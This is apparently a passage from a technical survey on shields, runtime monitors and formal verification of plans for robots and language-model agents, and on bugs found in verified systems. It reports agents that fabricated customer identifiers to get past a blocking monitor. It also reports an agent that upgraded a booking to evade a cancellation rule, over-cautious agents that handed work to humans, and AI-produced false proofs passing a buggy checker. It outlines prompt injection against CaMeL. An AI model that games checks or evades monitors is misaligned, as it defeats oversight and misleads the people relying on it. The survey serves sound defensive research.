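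The shield's own program must also be correct. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, notes that developers often treat enforcement programs as part of the trusted computing base, the components on which the security of the whole system depends. These programs therefore need their own proofs of correctness. The controller must not be able to change the shield's program or data, since a repaired controller could otherwise disable the shield by accident.

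Finally, the shield needs a safe action to choose. One always exists inside the winning region as long as the environment satisfies the assumptions, so the system has to be in that region when the shield takes over. A shield installed during a delivery also has to start from the rule state already reached.

### A robot that breaks no rule and never delivers

Even if all these premises hold, the argument covers only safety properties. Suppose the planning program again deletes the cleaning station from the approved hospital plan, but this time a shield blocks unsafe moves and makes the robot wait whenever it blocks one. The controller then repeats the blocked command.

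| Step | Controller's command | What the robot does | Rule state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | isolation room | enters the isolation room | contaminated |
| 2 | corridor A | enters corridor A | contaminated |
| 3 | ward | waits in corridor A | contaminated |
| 4 and later | ward | waits in corridor A | contaminated |

The shield keeps the robot from breaking the hygiene rule, but the delivery is never completed. A full check of the repaired plan would have revealed the missing cleaning before the robot set out, whereas with only the shield, hospital staff discover the problem when the medicine doesn't arrive.

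A deadline can turn part of this problem into a safety property. Bloem and colleagues replace "eventually" with "within b steps", where b is a fixed number. If the hospital robot has to reach the ward within 20 steps, the shield can track the time left and take over while the robot can still get there through the cleaning station. The shield then has to contain a working route, so it does part of the controller's job. It also needs assumptions about what could block that route.

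Georgescu and colleagues compute the winning region from a complete GR(1) specification, which includes liveness goals. Their shield blocks any move after which the environment could make a goal impossible, such as going through a one-way door that leads away from the ward. From every permitted state, some strategy still achieves the goals, but the controller doesn't have to follow it. The controller can wait in corridor A forever, and the shield will allow every step because the delivery is still possible.

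*Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) proposes a program that recommends actions instead of blocking them. It works for both safety and liveness properties, and if the controller doesn't follow its advice, the program adjusts it, as a car's navigation system does. The program could recommend sending the stuck robot to the cleaning station, but it can't guarantee that the controller will do so. Engineers who repair a shielded controller therefore still have to check its liveness properties.

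### When the shield itself needs repair

A shield's environment assumptions can fail during operation. Georgescu and colleagues' adaptive shield then repairs its own specification:

1. A monitor detects that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what happened.
3. A GR(1) solver checks whether the original guarantees are still achievable. If they are, it computes a new shield.
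4. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterstrategy, as in INPROVF. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this if necessary until the specification is achievable. The solver then computes the new shield.

The learning program uses inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules consistent with given examples. The observed execution is an example that the new assumptions must allow.

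In the mine, the pump has to be on in the step after high water, and off in the step after methane is present, because it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the next step has to satisfy both "pump on" and "pump off", so the shield has no legal action left. The repair drops the assumption and changes the first rule to

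G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

The pump now stays off whenever there is methane. The opposite repair would switch it on when the water is high, even if there is methane. Both specifications are achievable, so checking achievability alone doesn't determine which is better. Georgescu and colleagues choose the first because they consider pumping in methane highly dangerous. As with conflicting traffic rules, someone has to set this priority in advance.

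They trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held and tested them in another where it could fail. The rewards are negative because they combine penalties for electricity use, switching the pump and high water, so values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Tests that obeyed the repaired rules | Average reward in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 |
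| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with the original shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

The original shield in this comparison let the agent's choice through when no legal action was left. The adaptive shield replaced 19% of the agent's actions. Two learning methods that only discourage violations obeyed the rules during training but did so in only 1% of the tests. The adaptive shield's 100% measures compliance with the repaired rules, so a run in which the water stays high because of methane counts as a success even though it breaks one of the original rules.

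### A repair that gives up some rescues

The second test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the tests it used two per step once the oxygen level fell to 48.

The adaptive shield removed the failed assumption, but the solver showed that the submarine could no longer guarantee all its rescues. The repair deleted two of the rescue goals and kept the rule that the oxygen must never run out. In tests, the submarine never ran out of oxygen and scored an average of 59 points, while an agent with the original shield ran out every time and scored 0. With a shield computed in advance from the repaired specification, the average score was 76.

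One of the methods that discourage violations had failed in the mine. It too kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every test, but it scored only 20 points. The adaptive shield's score has a standard error of 20 points over five training runs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The success rate doesn't include the rescues.

The test also left the submarine enough oxygen to recover. From the maximum depth of 92, it needs 23 moves of four units each to reach the surface. This takes 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate, and 48 were left when the rate changed. If the rate had changed with 40 units left, the original shield could already have let the submarine go to the bottom, because returning took only 23 units at the old rate. No repair could then have brought it to the surface before the oxygen ran out.

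Georgescu and colleagues' soundness theorem does not establish their claim that the repaired winning region always contains the current state. It establishes only that the repaired specification is achievable from its initial states, that its assumptions allow the observed behaviour, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees have become stronger. A repair can meet all these conditions even when the current state, such as a submarine at the bottom with 40 units of oxygen, is outside the winning region. Meng and Kress-Gazit's repair of robot tasks avoids this gap by making the current state the new initial state before the solver checks the specification.

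After a successful repair, the new shield is correct for the new specification, so the controller again needs no safety check. Any re-checking now applies to the specification. The system records each change, so a reviewer can see that it deleted two rescue goals, but the new shield takes effect without waiting for anyone to approve the deletion.

### Choosing between possible repairs

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* shows that the first repair a program finds may give up more than necessary. Its example is an arbiter that gives two devices access to a data bus. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never give both devices access at once, and give no access while the bus is locked. The original specification assumes the bus is never locked. The table shows three ways to repair the specification after the bus locks.

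| Repair | New assumption about the bus | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | drops the ban on access while the bus is locked |
| B | it is never locked while a device has access | keeps all of them |
| C | it always becomes unlocked again | keeps all of them |

An earlier version of the method used in the adaptive shield found repair A, which lets the arbiter ignore the lock completely. The paper describes repairs that keep all the guarantees, such as B and C, as preferable and reports finding such repairs in all its case studies. Under the paper's formal definition, even a specification with no assumptions or guarantees is a valid repair, so a program needs a way to rank repairs.

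Repair B is weaker than it looks, however, because it assumes one of the rules that the arbiter is supposed to guarantee. "The bus is never locked while a device has access" means the same as "no device has access while the bus is locked". In an ordinary GR(1) formula, an arbiter that grants access to a locked bus therefore breaks the assumption at the same moment and still satisfies the specification. The assumption also allows the bus to stay locked forever after a request, in which case no arbiter could both grant the request and respect the lock. Repair C rules this out. B and C have the same guarantees, so a reviewer who compared only those would miss the difference.

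### What shields cost

The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second to compute and needed only 41 logic gates and five memory cells. The number of rules and signals matters more than the size of the controller, which the method doesn't examine. But in the worst case, computation time grows exponentially with the number of states in the rules' automaton, because the shield must track sets of possible states.

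Bloem and colleagues tested this with growing sets of rules for a bus arbiter, using a laptop and an unoptimised program.

| States in the rules' automaton | Inputs and outputs | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0.1 s |
| 15 | 8 | 65 s |
| 18 | 7 | 242 s |
| 17 | 9 | more than an hour |

These times are from 2015, and a current computer would be faster, but exponential growth would still limit the number of rules. Longer deadlines can also make a shield larger and slower to compute. For a rule that one event must happen before another, raising the deadline from 12 to 16 steps increased the computing time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the size of the shield from 2,901 to 13,140 gates. For the simpler rule "p happens within 256 steps", the shield took 33 seconds to compute and needed only 134 gates.

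The Seaquest shield worked with a much larger controller, a neural network that processes images of the screen. This was possible because the shield's own model described only a few quantities, such as the submarine's oxygen and depth. Georgescu and colleagues expect such simple descriptions to be harder to find for systems with complicated continuous movements.

They also warn that the repair program could become a bottleneck if the specification is large or needs frequent repairs. An ordinary shield can take minutes to compute without delaying anyone, because engineers compute it before the system starts and keep it when they repair the controller. An adaptive shield has to compute its replacement during operation, and a car approaching a stop line can't pause to wait for it as a video game can.

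## Language-model agents: checking and repairing plans made of tool calls

A monitor can leave a language-model agent stuck forever, just as a shield can leave a robot standing in a corridor. Such an agent uses a language model to decide which tools to call. A tool is a function of an outside system, such as one that looks up, cancels or refunds a reservation in an airline's database. Many of these calls are hard to undo, so the airline has to apply its rules before the agent makes them.

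Agents can still fail their tasks when a monitor blocks forbidden calls. The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes an experiment by Sah and colleagues in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and without a violation. When the monitor blocked a call, the agents made up customer identifiers to get past it and kept trying until the task was stuck. The experiment used only two models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

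Among the 38 studies in the survey, whose search ended in May 2026, only Agent-C replaced forbidden actions with permitted ones, and it could replace only one action at a time. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and slightly raised the share of completed tasks. The other systems blocked the action or stopped the task. Soteria, CaMeLoT and LOGIV, all published later in 2026, repair the plan instead.

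### A cancellation plan with a missing step

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's plan before the first tool call. The language model has to write the plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the work and whose edges are steps such as tool calls. An edge can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true for the agent to take the edge.

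In their example, a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123. The airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The language model writes this plan:

1. LOOKUP: get the reservation.
2. CHECK_AGE: compute the hours since the booking.
3. CHECK_RULES: if the result is at most 24, go to DO_CANCEL. Otherwise, go to NOT_PERMITTED and stop.
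4. DO_CANCEL: cancel the reservation, then go to DONE.

The plan omits the flown-status check. A customer who booked in the morning and flew at noon could still cancel in the evening, because the booking system carries out any cancellation it receives. The formal version of the rule is:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Before an agent cancels a reservation, it must call a tool that checks the flown status of the same reservation, and the call must return "true", meaning that no flight has been flown. LTL can express the order of these two calls with the weak until operator. But if its basic statements are only "the agent checks" and "the agent cancels", an agent could check RES456 and then cancel RES123 without violating the formula. Soteria's rules prevent this by comparing the arguments of the calls.

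Other rules concern the flow of data. For example, a refund amount has to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't refund an amount the language model invented.

### Checking every path before the first call

Soteria translates the plan into a program for Dafny, an automated verifier that tries to prove that stated conditions hold on every path. The translation adds three records that exist only for the proof: a step counter, a log of every call that a rule mentions, and a list of the calls that contributed to each variable. Dafny then has to prove from these records that all the rules hold at every final state.

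On the path to DONE, the log contains a cancellation but no flown-status check. The proof fails, and Soteria sends the name of the broken rule back to the language model, which writes a new version. In the main experiments, the model had eight retries. Simply adding the missing call is not always enough, as these versions show:

| Version of the plan | What the records contain at DONE | Result |
|---|---|---|
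| Original | a cancellation and no check | rejected |
| Checks after cancelling | a check with a later step number than the cancellation | rejected |
| Checks first but ignores the answer | an earlier check whose result may be false | rejected |
| Checks first and refuses if the answer is false | an earlier check whose result is true | accepted |

Dafny also checks each tool's contract, which resembles the description of a robot skill. For example, a payment tool may have the precondition that the amount is positive and the postcondition that it returns a confirmation number. At each call, Dafny must prove the precondition from facts already established in the plan, and can then assume the postcondition.

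A third check makes sure the plan can't get stuck. In CHECK_RULES, the guards "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every possible number of hours. If the second guard were "more than 25", a booking made 25 hours ago would leave the agent without a next step, and Soteria would reject the plan.

None of the three checks compares the plan with the customer's request. A plan that looks up the reservation and always refuses to cancel it would pass, unless its own contract required more. The proof also assumes that the tools satisfy their contracts. Soteria accepts only plans without loops, so it avoids the circular labels that complicate incremental checking of graphs with cycles.

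Dafny can fail to find a proof even for a correct plan, and Soteria stops each attempt after ten seconds per state. If no version passes within the retry limit, the agent receives the strongest partly verified one, with a warning about the rules that Dafny could not prove.

### Sub-plans verified once

Many requests combine standard procedures, such as a cancellation and a refund, so Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for them. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool. Each sub-plan has a contract, and Dafny uses this contract, not the sub-plan's steps, when it checks the larger plan. If the airline changes the steps of its refund procedure but keeps the same contract, it therefore has to verify only that procedure again, as with Bianculli and colleagues' annotated functions.

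A sub-plan's contract must mention everything that matters to the larger plan. Suppose the airline allows a refund or a voucher for a cancelled flight, but not both. A refund sub-plan and a voucher sub-plan can each obey this rule, while a plan that calls both breaks it. Dafny would detect the violation only if the contracts recorded the payments.

He and colleagues tested the effect of sub-plans on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. The agent plans again after each message from the customer, which gave 68 planning turns with sub-plans and 60 without.

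| | With sub-plans | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a plan | 8 states | 11 states |
| Verified at the first attempt | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Verified within the retry limit | 65 of 68 | 38 of 60 |

When the model had no sub-plans to reuse, it often broke a rule and repeated the failure in later attempts, because fixing it required a different plan. When it could reuse sub-plans, the remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which it could correct more easily. Reuse therefore helped the model write a plan that passes, in addition to any verification time it saved in Dafny.

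### A monitor on every call

A proof about the plan applies to the agent only if the agent follows the plan. In Soteria, a language model also carries out the plan, and it may make calls that the plan doesn't include. Soteria gives the model the plan as a flowchart and shortens it as results arrive. For example, if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, only the refusal remains in the flowchart.

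A monitor checks every call the agent proposes, much as a shield checks a robot's actions. It adds the proposed call to the list of earlier calls and evaluates the rules on the extended list. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 without the flown-status check, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent can then run the check and try again. The monitor adds very little time because it works directly on recorded calls and needs no solver.

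The monitor also stops the whole task if a tool's result contradicts the tool's contract, because the proof of the plan relied on that contract.

Like a shield, the monitor can't force the agent to take an action later. For example, one benchmark requires the agent to read back every file it writes. The monitor can report at the end that the agent didn't read a file back, whereas Dafny can require the read on every path of the plan in advance.

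Soteria also has a strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and lets the agent make only the calls in the plan. This mode doesn't need the monitor to check the rules. But if the customer also asks about a second reservation, strict mode blocks a harmless lookup that the monitor would allow.

He and colleagues measured what each part contributes by adding the parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks. A task counts as successful if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

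| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success / violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success / violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% / 13 | 32% / 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% / 10 | 32% / 24 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50% / 12 | 38% / 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 60% / 0 | 62% / 0 |

Verification alone removed only three violations with each model. The agent could depart from the plan, and some plans hadn't passed every check. The monitor removed the remaining violations and also brought the largest gain in success. The table doesn't include a version with the monitor and an unverified plan, so it doesn't show how much verification before execution adds when the monitor already checks every call.

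### Task success, cost and the meaning of 100%

The full evaluation covered 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks with files, documents and a computer terminal. He and colleagues compared Soteria with an agent given the rules only as text, with NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge each call, and with the rule-based monitors AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table shows the best alternative's success rate, followed by Soteria's.

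| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. Part of this gain came from agents that were too cautious without Soteria. In one retail task that required exchanging an item, Opus without a plan made 11 lookups and then passed the customer to a human. With Soteria, it completed the exchange in 11 calls because the plan specified when to make the change.

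On the file and terminal tasks, some of the improvement comes from how the benchmark counts success. Without guardrails, Opus completed 30.2% of these tasks but broke a rule in more than half of them. Soteria completed fewer tasks, 18.6%, but all without a violation.

Most of these figures come from a single attempt at each task. In a separate test, He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini but allowed only three retries for planning. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. With that model and retry limit, Soteria's advantage over the best alternative is uncertain.

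In conversations, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent because it writes a new plan after each message. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. On the file and terminal tasks, which need only one plan each, Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models, and less than half as much with Opus.

Soteria reached 100% conformance in every setting, meaning that no task contained a violation, while the alternatives reached at most 93%. A monitor that works correctly has to score 100%, because He and colleagues measured conformance with the same formal rules that the monitor enforces. They wrote 98 rules with the help of a language model and checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. While auditing the results, they corrected some of the rules and added missing ones.

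Some behaviour that the airline's policy forbids can still satisfy these rules. In one task, an agent without guardrails upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, which He and colleagues describe as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their modification rules allow a change of cabin, and their cancellation rules allow an agent to cancel business-class reservations, so an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, passed the flown-status check and then cancelled would satisfy both sets of rules.

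### From plan code to a state machine

CaMeLoT (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks plans that a language model writes as ordinary program code. It extends CaMeL, a defence developed at Google DeepMind against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. The other extracts information from emails and other untrusted texts but can't call tools. At each tool call, CaMeL checks where the data came from.

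CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before execution. It turns the plan's code into a state machine whose states are points in the program. Each state's labels record which tool the plan calls there, which tools it has already called, and whether each argument comes from a trusted source.

The rules are written in computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic. LTL describes one execution at a time, while CTL can also describe the different ways an execution could continue. AG φ means that φ holds at every point on every path, AF φ means that every path eventually reaches φ, and EF φ means that at least one path does.

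Suppose a plan reads a chat channel, asks the second model to find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends a message to that address. An attacker could have planted a false address, so the plan breaks this rule:

AG(the plan sends a message → the recipient is trusted)

The model checker nuXmv returns the path to the forbidden call as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes that path in English, and the first model revises the plan. nuXmv then checks the revised plan, and the cycle repeats until a plan passes or the repair budget runs out.

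The state machine leaves out the conditions of loops and branches. At each loop, it allows both another round and an exit, so it includes every real execution and possibly some that can't happen. Suppose a plan loops over the open alerts, confirms inside the loop that a computer is infected, and disconnects the computer after the loop. One path in the state machine skips the loop, so the checker reports a missing confirmation, even if there is always at least one open alert.

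The extra paths in the state machine can only cause false alarms when a rule applies to all paths, but they can hide a mistake when only some path must satisfy the rule. In a banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if the recent transactions look suspicious, so changing it must remain possible after the agent has read them. If the plan's test for suspicious transactions can never succeed, the plan can never change the password, but it still passes the check because the state machine contains a path that does.

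### What CaMeLoT caught

Nikolaou and colleagues first tried to reproduce CaMeL's 28 rules, and could fully express 22 of them before execution. The other six depend on facts known only later, such as who can read a shared file. They then ran both systems on 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the plans. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. The table shows the other 75.

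| | CaMeL allows the plan | CaMeL blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeLoT allows the plan | 42 | 9 |
| CaMeLoT blocks it | 7 | 17 |

The systems agreed in 59 cases. In the nine cases that only CaMeLoT allowed, passing the check before execution would have been a poor substitute for CaMeL's checks during execution, so CaMeLoT keeps both. Rejecting a plan early saves the tool calls and model calls that the agent would have made before reaching the forbidden step.

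In a second experiment, the agent responded to security alerts at a company. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan of eight calls, then seven unsafe variants that each broke a different rule. For example, one variant never closed its incident ticket, and another disconnected a computer before confirming that it was infected. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows that the systems differ in what they can check, but not how often that difference matters.

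One of these rules requires human approval before the agent disconnects a computer. The formula tests only whether the plan has already called the tool that requests approval. In the safe plan, the agent requests approval and then disconnects the computer without using the answer. This plan passes the check even if the human says no, unless the tool stops the plan after a refusal. Soteria's flown-status rule avoids this gap by requiring the answer to be "true".

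A plan can obey every security rule and still ignore the user's request. To catch this, CaMeLoT can extract requirements from the request, such as "the agent must send a message". A plan that always refuses would fail a check against such a requirement. A language model writes each requirement by filling in one of ten fixed templates, and ordinary code turns the result into a CTL formula. CaMeLoT identified exactly the right required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. In the other 12, the check could require the wrong actions.

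None of the experiments measures how often a counterexample leads to a good repair. Nikolaou and colleagues switched repair off in the first experiment, except for code that CaMeLoT couldn't process. In the others, they tested only whether the checker can distinguish good plans from bad ones.

### Keeping the steps that a failure doesn't affect

In both systems, the language model may rewrite any part of the plan. *LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system for robots, instead works out which steps a failure affects and tries to keep the others. It uses a planning language rather than a temporal logic, and describes every action by its preconditions and effects. As in GR(1), a rule about the past therefore has to be part of the state, for instance as the precondition "not contaminated" for entering the ward.

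Before execution, LOGIV records which step supplies each condition that a later step needs. In one task, a robot builds a small bridge by placing two supports, grasping a beam and laying it across them. If a support slips before the robot grasps the beam, the step "place support" is already complete, but the condition that step supplied no longer holds. LOGIV's record shows that laying the beam depends on that condition, so the system starts a repair before the robot lays the beam, which would otherwise fall into the gap.

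The repair keeps the two remaining steps and calculates what must be true before them by working backwards from the goal:

1. Laying the beam requires both supports in place and the beam in the gripper.
2. Grasping the beam puts it in the gripper and requires the gripper to be empty.
3. The repair must therefore end with both supports in place and an empty gripper.

An ordinary planner finds steps that achieve this, and LOGIV places them before the two steps it kept. The plan validator VAL then checks the entire remaining plan, from the robot's current state to the goal. If one of the kept steps fails, LOGIV lets the planner replace that step and those that depend on it, then tries again. Lu and colleagues don't guarantee that the repair is as small as possible or that LOGIV finds a repair whenever one exists.

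LOGIV was tested on 20 simulated tasks for two-armed robots and on three tasks with real robots. In the real-robot trials, successes rose from 12 to 17 out of 30. Further tests removed one part at a time to measure what local repair contributes. Each figure from these tests comes from 100 simulated runs in which something disturbed the robot's work.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 60% |
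| Replans all remaining steps | 54% |
| Doesn't validate the repaired plan | 57% |
| Doesn't check whether earlier results still hold | 48% |

Replanning everything also made the robot repeat an average of 1.6 steps whose results were still valid, compared with 0.2 for the full system. Validation changed the task completion rate by only three percentage points, which could be chance in 100 runs, but it raised the share of lost conditions that the robot restored, from 62% to 72%.

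### Repairs that need no language model

Some repairs follow directly from the description of the actions. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) makes such repairs to plans that a language model writes for household robots. It simulates each plan step by step. If the robot tries to grasp a cup that is out of reach, GAVEL inserts a step to move the robot to the cup. If the cup is in a closed cupboard, GAVEL also inserts a step to open the cupboard and a later one to close it. The language model writes a new plan only when no such edit is available.

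On 100 tasks with reference plans of 8 to 17 steps, the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded in 41.2% without help. Sending errors back to the model raised this to 76.4%, with 2.7 requests per task. GAVEL's own edits raised it to 76.2% with a single request. Combining the two methods raised it to 91.8%.

Such an edit can pass simply because no rule forbids it, as can the skills that a language model proposes in INPROVF. GAVEL's method would have a hospital robot open a closed medicine cabinet unless a separate rule forbade it.

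### What each system checks again

All four systems check a repaired plan before using it, and none relies on a record of unchanged results the way the network checker does.

| System | What a repair may change | What the system checks again | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | the whole top-level plan | the whole top-level plan | proofs of the sub-plans |
| CaMeLoT | the whole plan | the whole plan | nothing |
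| LOGIV | the affected steps, and more if the first repair fails | all remaining steps | unaffected steps, but not the result of their earlier check |
| GAVEL | the steps around an error, or the whole plan after a new request | the whole plan | nothing |

LOGIV shows that keeping part of a plan and keeping part of a proof are separate decisions. An unchanged step can still fail if the new steps before it have used the gripper or moved a support. Checking the complete remaining plan catches such failures without having to work out which earlier results still hold.

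The available timings suggest that full checks take little time on plans of this size. On plans averaging about 19 steps, Wang and colleagues measured an average planning time of 16.5 seconds with GPT-5.6 Sol, both with and without GAVEL, even though GAVEL simulates the whole plan again after every edit. With Claude Sonnet 5, GAVEL raised the average from 18.0 to 18.2 seconds. LOGIV limits VAL to five seconds per check. Soteria's planning stage delayed the conversation by a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the model, and by less than eight seconds in 99% of turns, but He and colleagues don't report how much of that time Dafny took. Nikolaou and colleagues state that checking a plan of realistic size takes far less time than executing it, but they don't give times.

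Storing old results would save little time for most of these plans. Writing a new plan takes longer than checking it, so a system gains more by avoiding requests to the language model, as GAVEL does, or by making the first plan more likely to pass, as Soteria does with sub-plans. He and colleagues also suggest storing whole plans for common requests, to avoid writing a new one after every message.

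A system can also save time by checking only the rules that concern the repaired plan. CaMeLoT selects rules whose tools appear in the plan or in the settings for the type of task. The settings matter when a repair removes a step. If the model deletes the call that disconnects an infected computer, a selection based only on the new plan could drop the rule that requires this call, and the plan would pass.

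Full checks may be less practical for longer plans. Dantas and colleagues report that the model-checking systems in their survey handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while some programming tasks involve hundreds. They also report that the tool AgentProof took less than a second to run simpler checks on the structure of workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. Many branches or several agents acting at once would also make full checks slower, so contracts between parts of the plan would save more time.

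## Errors found in systems that had been verified

Checking a whole repaired plan again avoids relying on outdated results, but it doesn't help if the rules, the model or the checking program is wrong. He et al., for example, corrected some of Soteria's rules only when they audited its results. Researchers have looked for such errors most thoroughly in verified software, where they can run the finished program and compare its behaviour with what the proof was supposed to guarantee.

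### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that keep copies of data on several servers. Each has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof. The team spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with a program that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and caused operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

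| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

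Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the environment, such as the assumption that the network never duplicates a packet. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang. The proofs covered the protocols that coordinate the servers. These protocols are notoriously hard to get right, but the team found no bugs in them. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked where developers applied them.

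The gap in IronFleet's specification matters most for repairs. The specification didn't require the server to ignore duplicate requests, although the original server did. Without this feature, a client's request to add 1 to a counter could add 2 if the network delivered it twice. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the changed server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include ignoring duplicates. A client program that relied on the feature would still get wrong results after the change.

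### Later cases

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries with verified parts. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. One specification contained a wrong constant, so proving that a program matches it doesn't show that the program computes the right result.

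The libraries' developers dispute part of this account. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) responded with three bugs, two in a specification and one in a proof. Bhargavan's team re-verifies all the code before accepting any change, which catches proofs that the change has invalidated but not a specification that was wrong from the start. Bhargavan reports that the developers had to correct specifications in an older library twice in nine years.

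A test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct, also found errors only outside the verified part. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, reports that 105 million automated test runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. The runs revealed a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the proof language, and a crash in an unverified archive reader.

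*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. Four of the solvers, including Z3, sometimes reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. Dafny, the verifier that Soteria uses, searches for violations with Z3, so a wrong "no solution" could let a forbidden plan pass. The fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given.

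Philipp's system accepts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts a certificate for it. An early version of one checker had its "success" and "failure" exits swapped, so it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. It passed verification because the proof did not cover the exits. The developers then extended the proof to cover them.

Ordinary users may never run into such bugs, but an AI agent rewarded for passing a check has an incentive to find them. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's central checker because of a bug. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) recommends also using an up-to-date version of a second checker, which didn't have this bug. An older version of the second checker had a different bug, and a single false proof could exploit both bugs.

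### From English rules to formulas

A rule can also be wrong before checking begins if someone translates it badly. Several studies measured how often language models write LTL formulas with the intended meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas and turned them into 5,900 English sentences for models to translate back. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) present systems that combine a language model with automatic checks on its formulas.

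| Test | Model or system | Formulas with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa, real requirements | GPT 5.2, the best of six | 83% at the first attempt |
| Bayat and colleagues, generated sentences | Claude Opus 4.7, the best of five | 69% |
| Bayat and colleagues, robot navigation | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B, a small model, with automatic checks | 38.5% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | its own system | 27.8% |

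The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and would probably do better. The scores also depend heavily on the test. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested. They also had to rewrite 29.3% of their paraphrased sentences by hand, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points, so faults in the English caused some of the apparent translation errors.

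Automatic checks on a formula's form don't catch most of these errors. In the NeuroNL2LTL test, 86.2% of the formulas had valid syntax, could be satisfied and weren't trivially true, but fewer than a third of those had the right meaning. The steps after translation were much more reliable. Bayat and colleagues obtained a controller for 97% of the correctly translated robot tasks that their software supported, and every controller satisfied its formula.

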